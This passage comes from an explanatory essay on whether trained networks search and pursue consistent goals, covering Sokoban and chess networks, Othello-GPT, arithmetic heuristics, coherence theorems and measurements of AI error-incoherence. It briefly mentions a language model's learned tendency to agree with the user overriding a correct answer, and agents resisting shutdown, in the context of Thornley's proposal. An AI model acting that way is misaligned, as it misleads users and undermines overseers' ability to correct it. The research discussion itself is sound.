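The mechanism breaks down on larger boards. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. It can solve a certain zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, because activations fade as a route gets longer. For example, suppose each step preserved 80% of the activation. Only 11% would be left after ten squares and 0.1% after thirty. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would preserve 96% per step, leaving 66% after ten squares and 29% after thirty. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors made it unreliable. On a 40-by-40 board with a factor of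 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network couldn't backtrack.

(The network's final decision layer accepts only boards of the original size, so for larger boards they replaced it with a small probe. Some failures there could come from the probe, but the fading was visible in the path channels themselves.)

A textbook search program would still work on a larger board, but it would take longer. Training didn't favour a program that general, because weights strong enough for a 10-by-10 board already got the maximum score. The network had learned a search whose signal becomes too weak on larger boards, but if we saw only the failures, we might conclude that it had memorised small levels.

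Gradient descent found the search without much difficulty. The mutual suppression between directions had formed after 19 million of the 2 billion steps of training, and four more networks that started from different random weights developed similar channels and kernels. This suggests that search is useful before all its parts are in place, probably because extending a route by even one square improves play.

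### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a mesa-optimiser because it plans internally and has a learned measure of how good its plans are. They find this measure in the path channels. Targets contribute positive numbers, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network chooses the route with the higher numbers. The activations therefore work somewhat like a *value function*, which estimates how good it is to take a given action in a given situation.

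This measure differs from the reward the network was trained on. The network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step. The step penalty means shorter routes earn more reward, but longer routes don't have lower activations. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses competing routes.

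Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The mechanism selects whichever route is completed first and most strongly, although an observer of ordinary games would infer an objective that favours short routes.

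Whether this counts as an explicit objective depends on how separate the objective has to be from the rest of the network. The network ranks candidate routes and the ranking determines what the agent does, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser fairly well. But it uses the same numbers to store a route and to rate it, and the same weights to predict where a push will lead and to pass the ratings along. The target squares are easy to change, since they differ from level to level, but making the network keep boxes off targets would presumably require changing weights in several places.

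The task and the architecture both favoured search. The training set had 900,000 levels, far too many to learn separately, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. A DRC also reuses its weights on every pass, so it doesn't need a new copy of a routine for each step of a search. However, Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in DRC networks that make only one pass per move, and in a ResNet, which passes its input through its layers once, so planning doesn't require repeated passes, at least in Sokoban. A direct test of the efficiency argument would vary the number of levels and passes, and measure how much each network relies on its stored routes.

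### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a search program with a network that learned to imitate the results of such searches. Leela's network contains at least part of what a search needs, although Vendrov expected AlphaZero's network to do no search when it plays without the search program.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and on its own it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The paper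 counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela's top move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's output did not depend on the third move, replacing the activations of the square where that move ends should affect the output no more than doing the same for most other squares.

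In the tenth layer, patching that square lowered the log odds (a logarithmic scale for probabilities) of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

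Jenner and colleagues also traced how information about the third move reaches the first. In a transformer, *attention heads* copy information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head in the twelfth layer often copies from the third move's square to the first move's. When they set the single number that controls this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

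Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. When they stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. These heads look like the repeated copies of a routine that Conjecture argued transformers would contain. They probably also have simpler uses, such as detecting which pieces are currently under attack.

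These experiments show that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, but not that it compares different lines. They used hard puzzles that Leela had solved, an unusually large share of which involved sacrifices. In ordinary positions, it may rely on heuristics.

### Further ahead, and along two lines

Counting both sides' moves, the player's own later moves are the third, fifth and seventh. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most groups of five-move puzzles. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

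The effects were strongest when the opponent's reply ended on the square the player had just moved to, as when the opponent takes a sacrificed piece, and the player then moved somewhere else. They were weakest when the player moved to the square of the opponent's last reply. Cruz also patched whole heads. In three-move puzzles, patching the head that Jenner and colleagues had found had the largest effect, lowering the log odds by 0.73 in puzzles with the sacrifice pattern. That head also carries information back from the fifth move and, to a small extent, from the seventh. It matters most when checkmate is near, while another head matters more when checkmate is further away.

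Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave similar probabilities to two first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines, which would be search even in Vendrov's sense. But the effects were smaller than for a single line, and the largest group of puzzles shown had only 111.

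Probes predicted the opponent's replies accurately, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. Leela may use the information indirectly, or may hardly need it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

Cruz says the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network might have stored a rule that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain file, and that rule would make the rook's square as important as planning would. Changing the rules of chess slightly could help distinguish the two, because a planner could reuse its look-ahead machinery while many stored patterns would become useless.

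The influence of later moves may fade because the network has a fixed number of layers and each additional move takes more computation. It may also fade because positions that depend on the seventh move are rare in training.

### When stored preferences overrule look-ahead

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which reveals the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final layer chose a different one. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for hard puzzles, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

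The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching had much the same effects as before, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one position with a forced checkmate, cutting the single connection in the twelfth layer lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they steered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

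The preference for safety is still useful in most games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1,670. With a gap that size, the stronger player can expect about 97% of the points.

Leela's training targets wouldn't have taught it this mistake either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates those targets on the forgotten puzzles, and the search gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average. Such positions probably never came up in training. Leela therefore seems to combine look-ahead with stored preferences that suit ordinary games, and in rare positions the preferences override the look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this causally in only one network, and they don't know how it implements the preference. But their result limits what we can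 conclude from finding an algorithm inside a network, because something else may determine the output.

### Many small rules

Networks trained on other tasks rely much more on small rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves without seeing a board or the rules. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves describes the board very indirectly. Even so, over 99% of the moves the model predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

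Researchers found that the Othello model first updates an internal representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Simple probes can read the state of each square and which discs have just flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* describes individual neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. One such rule might be "if c4 is empty, d4 is white and e4 is black, then Black may play c4". Enough of these rules together can identify every legal move without looking ahead.

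We would expect this from the task, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board. Training also rewarded the network for continuing the list, not for winning. The network therefore has an accurate model of a world but doesn't need a plan or a goal in that world. A planner could use such a model, but finding one in a network is weaker evidence than finding a planner.

Arithmetic is a more surprising case, because there is a short, exact method that schoolchildren learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) report that language models instead use a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron raises the scores of answers such as "5", "05" and "005". They classify it under both a rule for results between 4 and 6 and a rule for results that match the pattern 005.

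Such rules can together produce a correct answer. As an invented example, suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron responds to the rough size of the numbers and raises the score of every answer from 80 to 89. Another responds when the numbers end in 7 and 8 and raises the score of every answer that ends in 5. Only 85 gets both increases, so the model outputs 85, although no part of it carried a digit.

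Training that strongly favoured short programs should have found the schoolbook method. The result fits Vendrov's view better, since many rough rules can run in parallel in one pass, whereas carrying digits takes a series of steps. Training pressure also matters. The networks that grokked modular addition learned a general calculation, but they were trained on nothing else for thousands of steps, usually with a penalty on large weights. A language model has to use the same weights for arithmetic and everything else people write about.

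The Sokoban network is also made of small rules, such as the one that copies an activation to the next square. Together they amount to search because each rule works on the output of the last, so a route can grow for as long as the signal lasts, and a wall at the far end can change the choice at the start. In the arithmetic example, each rule contributes once and the model adds up the results. To tell whether a network searches, we therefore have to look at how its parts combine, not just whether they are simple.

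### Planning in language models

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it may represent later tokens in advance. In a 2023 experiment cited by Jenner and colleagues, Pal and colleagues used probing to partly predict a model's future tokens from its activations at earlier positions. This result can be explained without planning. If a letter is about a birthday, activations that represent the topic help the model choose the next word, and they also make "cake" more likely three words later.

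Rhyming verse is a better test, because the word at the end of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. A model that plans would choose a rhyme early and write towards it, while a model that doesn't would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. If researchers change an early representation of the rhyming word, only the model that plans should change the words leading up to the rhyme.

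In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry. Taufeeque and colleagues count this work as mechanistic evidence that language models predict future tokens. They add that its explanations rest on measured causal effects and hold only for the particular prompt, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input. The poetry result is therefore evidence that the model looks ahead to a chosen word. It is weaker evidence that the model compares several complete lines, and it doesn't show how often the model plans in ordinary prose.

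This kind of planning is consistent with the efficiency arguments. Representing one or two candidate rhymes in advance takes little computation, and it helps the model predict what human poets write, since they plan their rhymes too.

Work from 2026 adds examples of simpler machinery and of conflict between mechanisms. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network, which predicts turns much as a language model predicts words, is an example of simpler machinery. A controller could steer by its goal compass, correcting its course after each move, without planning the route in advance.

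Sandmann and colleagues compare their forgotten puzzles with a finding by Wang and colleagues (2026). In language models, a correct answer can be readable in the middle layers, but a tendency to agree with the user can then override it in the late layers. Halawi and colleagues reported something similar in 2024 for models whose prompts contained false examples. Neither finding shows that the model reached the correct answer by search, since it could have recalled a fact. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether stored tendencies also override solutions that a language model has worked out step by step, for example in mathematics.

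## Does selection push behaviour toward maximising one utility function?

A network made of local rules, look-ahead and stored preferences might still behave like an ideal agent. According to one argument in the AI safety literature, strong enough selection would produce this behaviour whatever the network's components. An agent whose choices don't fit any single utility function will, in some situations, give up something it wants and get nothing in return. Selection removes systems that waste resources, so the more strongly a process selects, the closer its products should come to maximising expected utility. Selected and designed systems might still differ inside, but someone predicting their behaviour could ignore the difference.

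### A trader who goes round in circles

The argument starts from the *money pump*. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one she likes better. She starts with a cherry. She pays a cent to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. She has a cherry again but is three cents poorer, and after a thousand rounds she has lost $30.

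No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. A trader who did assign numbers to the three fruits would move to a higher number with every swap she paid for, so she could make at most two such swaps and could never return to the fruit she started with.

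Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adds the condition that the agent knows in advance what decisions it will face. Otherwise we could blame its losses on ignorance rather than its preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

Cycles are only one way to depart from expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

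- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that may yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

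The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Writers on AI safety had often cited it and several others as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow a *dominated* strategy. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Thornley found that none of the theorems proves this. The closest is the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must follow a dominated strategy.

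Thornley illustrates incompleteness with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither to the other. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it choose the egg. If it still prefers neither with the dollar added, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

We can try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the agent's egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. The agent doesn't prefer what it has in either case, so it might accept both offers and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by following a rule that Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule may swap the egg and the dollar for the album, but it will then keep the album. Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against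 its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen worked out a similar rule formally in 2023.

A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has an exact price for switching between any two states of the world, and nobody can pump money out of it. If it would pay to go from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first. The commenter acknowledged that exact prices assume completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, which an agent can avoid without having a utility function.

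Other defenders of coherence arguments point out that Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, whereas an agent with a utility function over outcomes can avoid these pumps without any memory. Selection might therefore favour complete preferences when memory is scarce, because they are the simpler protection. This argument is weaker for a language model, which can read its own earlier choices in the text. Defenders also argue, correctly, that an agent with a single gap in its preferences behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. But an agent can have many gaps and still follow the rule, and its behaviour may then be quite different.

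Incomplete preferences might even be useful. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes deliberately training AI agents to have them, so that the agents stay useful but have no reason to resist being shut down.

### A committee whose members can veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Suppose a committee of two, John and David, is choosing pizza toppings. The scores in this example are invented.

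| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both committee members, John and David, agree to swap mushroom for pepperoni. David vetoes any switch away from anchovy, and John vetoes any switch to it. Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. It accepts a trade only if neither member's score falls and at least one rises, so no series of trades can return it to where it began.

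Yet no utility function over toppings describes its choices. The committee won't trade anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of them for anchovy, so a utility function would have to give all three the same value. But the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth shows that one can still number the options so that every accepted trade leads to a higher number, but several numberings work, and anchovy's rank differs between them.

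The committee is safe from exploitation, but it misses opportunities. In an example from a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, the committee has mushroom and can reach pepperoni only by way of anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, although both members would prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could instead sign a contract in which John allows the swap to anchovy and David allows the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

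Suppose John and David have the scores in the table, the first offer has arrived, and the second will follow with probability $p$. Under the contract, John can expect a score of $3p$, which is better than his present 1 if $p$ is greater than one third. David can expect $3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p$, which is always better than 1. If the chance is 50%, both should sign. Someone who added the two scores would also accept both trades, since the totals are 2 for mushroom, 3 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni. Contracts can therefore bring a committee closer to maximising a single utility function.

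This argument for convergence is better than the money pump because it requires only a chance of gain, not an exploiter. But part of the committee's loss comes from judging each trade separately. If an agent with incomplete preferences knows it will be offered pepperoni later, it can plan to accept anchovy in the meantime without first deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings. The case for a single utility function is strongest when later offers are uncertain and the agent has to weigh one member's risk against the other's gain. Even then, parts of a brain or a network don't make contracts, so selection would have to produce an equivalent arrangement. It would do so only if the missed opportunities lowered the score and small changes led to that arrangement.

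### Utility functions over whole histories

Even if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy all the axioms, we may learn little about its behaviour from that. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that a utility function can rate the history that actually happened above every other history. The trader who lost $30 maximises a function that ranks going round in circles above everything else, so by that standard she hasn't wasted her money. Like the bottle cap's objective, a function chosen this way can't be used to predict behaviour.

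The claim has content if we restrict what the utility function may refer to, for example to fruit and money. The trader then fails the test. But the axioms don't include this restriction, so adding it means assuming something about what the agent cares about.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the connection is a pressure toward such behaviour. A pressure can exist without logically guaranteeing that agents have goals, so Shah's objection doesn't refute her claim.

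Selection does supply the kind of restriction that makes the claim informative, because it scores particular things, such as offspring, points or profits. If a trader's score is her bank balance, paying to trade in a circle lowers it whatever she wants. But the pressure then comes from the score, and consistency matters only to the extent that it affects the score. A trader who steadily gives all her money away has perfectly consistent preferences and finishes with less than the one who traded in a circle. A bird that consistently preferred pebbles to worms would starve, while one with cyclic preferences among three equally nourishing kinds of worm might do fine. Selection can therefore favour an inconsistent system with roughly the right preferences over a consistent one with the wrong preferences.

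### Which inconsistencies affect the score

A money pump also works only if somebody offers the trades. If nobody ever offers the trader a cherry for her apple, she never spends more than a consistent trader would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full cycle loses her 3 units and comes up once in 1,000 decisions, an average loss of 0.003 units per decision. If checking each choice for consistency used computation worth 0.01 units, selection would favour leaving the cycle alone. The check would be worthwhile only if the cycle came up more than once in 300 decisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a similar argument by Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits.

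In some environments, other systems search for an agent's weaknesses. A trading program competes with others that profit from any pattern they can exploit, and an adversary that generates training levels, like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, can look for situations where an agent does badly. Selection should remove more inconsistencies in these environments than in ones without such opponents.

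Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula for how strongly a score acts against a particular mistake. An agent bets on one of two outcomes, whose probabilities are $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} - m$. It makes the worse bet with probability $w$. Its *regret*, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

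Suppose selection keeps only agents with regret of at most 0.02. If the better outcome has a 75% probability, then $m = 0.25$, and an agent can make the wrong bet at most 3% of the time. If the better outcome has a 51% probability, the agent can be wrong 51% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and still pass. Agents must therefore make the distinctions that greatly affect their score, but they can make almost any error about the rest. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

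Training can also impose completeness through the form of its data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that when developers collect human preferences to train AI systems, they generally make people choose between two answers and don't let them say the two are incomparable. If the developers fit a single numerical score to those choices, the base objective ranks every pair of answers. The trained system may not have such a complete ranking itself, because it only needs to produce answers that score well.

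### Firms and organisms that seem to maximise

Economists and biologists have long argued over whether selection leads to maximisation. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where there will still be traffic later, although no traveller planned for it. Alchian argued that firms that make a profit likewise survive in a market, whether they profit through calculation, imitation or luck.

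In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximised expected returns, because firms that behaved very differently would be unlikely to survive. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could.

Alchian recognised that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. If every bakery in a town wastes 5% of its flour, they can all stay in business until a more efficient one opens. How close firms come to maximum profit depends on how many better ways of working their competitors have found, and how quickly less efficient firms lose customers.

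In biology, Alan Grafen proved links between the equations for changes in gene frequencies and the description of organisms as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. The links hold under stated assumptions, and they don't guarantee that a population ever reaches the maximum. Sickle-cell anaemia is a standard example of why a population might not reach it. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are the best protected, but when two of them have children, on average only half the children also have one copy. A quarter have none, and a quarter have two and develop the disease. Selection therefore can't produce a population in which everyone has one copy.

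The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to describe an organism as an agent only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they contribute to one overall goal. This unity can fail when what helps some genes spread harms the other genes in the same body. For example, selection favours some stretches of mouse DNA because they get into most of a male's offspring instead of the usual half, even though inheriting two copies can kill a mouse or make it sterile. A mouse is still usually unified enough for the description to be useful, because most of its genes can spread only by helping it reproduce.

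An as-if description also doesn't specify the mechanism. It fits a firm that calculates, a firm that copies its neighbours and a leaf that bends toward light, as long as their results are close to the maximum. The mechanism matters when conditions change. If the petrol stations moved, a traveller with a map could change roads, but one who had found them by luck would run out of fuel.

### What competent agents must know

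Selection may constrain a system's world model more tightly than its goals. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme on both. A selection theorem describes the goals, world models or other structures that selection will favour across a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains that this selection may be natural, or may come from a researcher who scraps some designs or a market that bankrupts some traders. Wentworth observes that coherence theorems aren't directly about selection. They prove that some other strategy does better than an incoherent one, and we then expect selection to favour the better strategy, all else being equal.

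The most precise results so far concern world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions. A goal's depth is the number of steps it contains. The proof assumes that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

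In the proof, we extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. To find out how often pressing a button opens a door, for example, we tell the agent to press it 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two results: the door opens at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 69 or less, and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 70 or more. The value of $r$ at which it switches reveals the probability, even though we only watch its first action for each $r$. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a model that predicts what each action will do.

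An imperfect agent switches at a slightly different point, which limits the accuracy of the model. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals up to a depth of 101, and at most 0.007 for goals up to a depth of 10,001. An agent that handles longer goals must have a more accurate model, but it may still know little about rare events, whose probabilities can be smaller than the error.

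The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent can see the full state and doesn't choose randomly. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states, on agents that failed some goals completely. The model was still accurate on average if the agents did well on average. But they also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. For example, it can know which action is most likely to open a door without knowing how likely that is.

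An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes nearly the best decision after each of a large set of changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem requires good decisions after changes to every variable in the environment, far more than anyone has tested in a real system. It also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that the observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment in ways that matter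 to that utility. The last assumption excludes games like Sokoban, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be proved without it.

Two papers from 2026 relax some of the assumptions in the theorem about goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent that chooses at random must still learn about its environment if its failure rate is below one half. Nayebi requires only good average performance on a specified set of tasks. When the agent can't see the full state of its environment, different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations, so an observer can't always recover the true one. The agent must still remember enough of the past to distinguish situations where its tasks require clearly different predictions.

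None of these theorems shows that the agent has a separable goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others. Planning works out behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and behaviour. Their own method takes the behaviour and the goal as given and recovers the model. They also say that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans. An agent that plans every move could make the same choices as one that looks up its moves in an enormous table with an entry for every goal and situation. The method would then recover the same model from both.

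## Measurements of how consistently AI models pursue goals

Theorems about capable agents do not show how close existing AI models come to pursuing one consistent set of goals. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made an early attempt to investigate this in his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on the assumption that more intelligent systems will pursue their goals more coherently, which he doubted because people are intelligent and still constantly undermine their own plans.

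### Judging intelligence and coherence

Fourteen scientists he knew volunteered to help test the idea. Four people each listed one kind of entity (machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions), for a total of 60. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence group was asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". None of the volunteers knew the hypothesis, and each saw the entities in a different random order.

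Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group considered them more intelligent. The second group also ranked the models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Raters mostly agreed on intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed so much that the raters may have understood coherence differently.

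Critics replied that complex behaviour is simply harder to describe. A ball rolling downhill acts as if it were minimising its potential energy, and one short formula covers everything it does. A crow does many more things in many more places, so no short formula will cover them, even if they all serve the crow's goals. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but that we understand fewer of their actions.

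The rankings might look different if the raters had watched each entity deal with an unfamiliar obstacle. For example, a thirsty rat could learn to press a lever that dispensed water, while an oak tree would go on growing as before. The rat is therefore better at pursuing water, even though the oak is easier to describe.

Part of the pattern may also come from how the institutions were selected. People list institutions they have heard of, and an institution can become famous by being clever or by pursuing one aim single-mindedly. If institutions that are neither stay obscure, the two traits will tend to be negatively correlated among famous institutions, even if they are unrelated among institutions in general.

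A less coherent agent can still be more effective if it is capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent can achieve roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently achieves 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 50% achieves 50. He described the survey as a pilot with suggestive results, and called for experiments that didn't rely on opinions.

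### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

He later joined such an experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and checked whether they failed in the same way each time. They split each model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out on average.

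Suppose the right answer is 10, one model always answers 12, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half.

| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12 at random | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two models are equally wrong, but only the first errs in a consistent direction, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would. Hägele and colleagues compare the second kind of failure to an industrial accident. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

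The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answering questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts.

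When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. Harder questions usually involve longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same science question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. Repairs that took more actions than the median showed the same pattern.

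Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved their answers and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also helped, because scattered errors partly cancel. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

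### Whether larger models fail more consistently

The effect of model size on the share of errors that came from variance depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues sorted the general-knowledge questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. The share from variance fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In Gemma 3 models, the share also rose with size on the hardest questions and fell in the other four groups. Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

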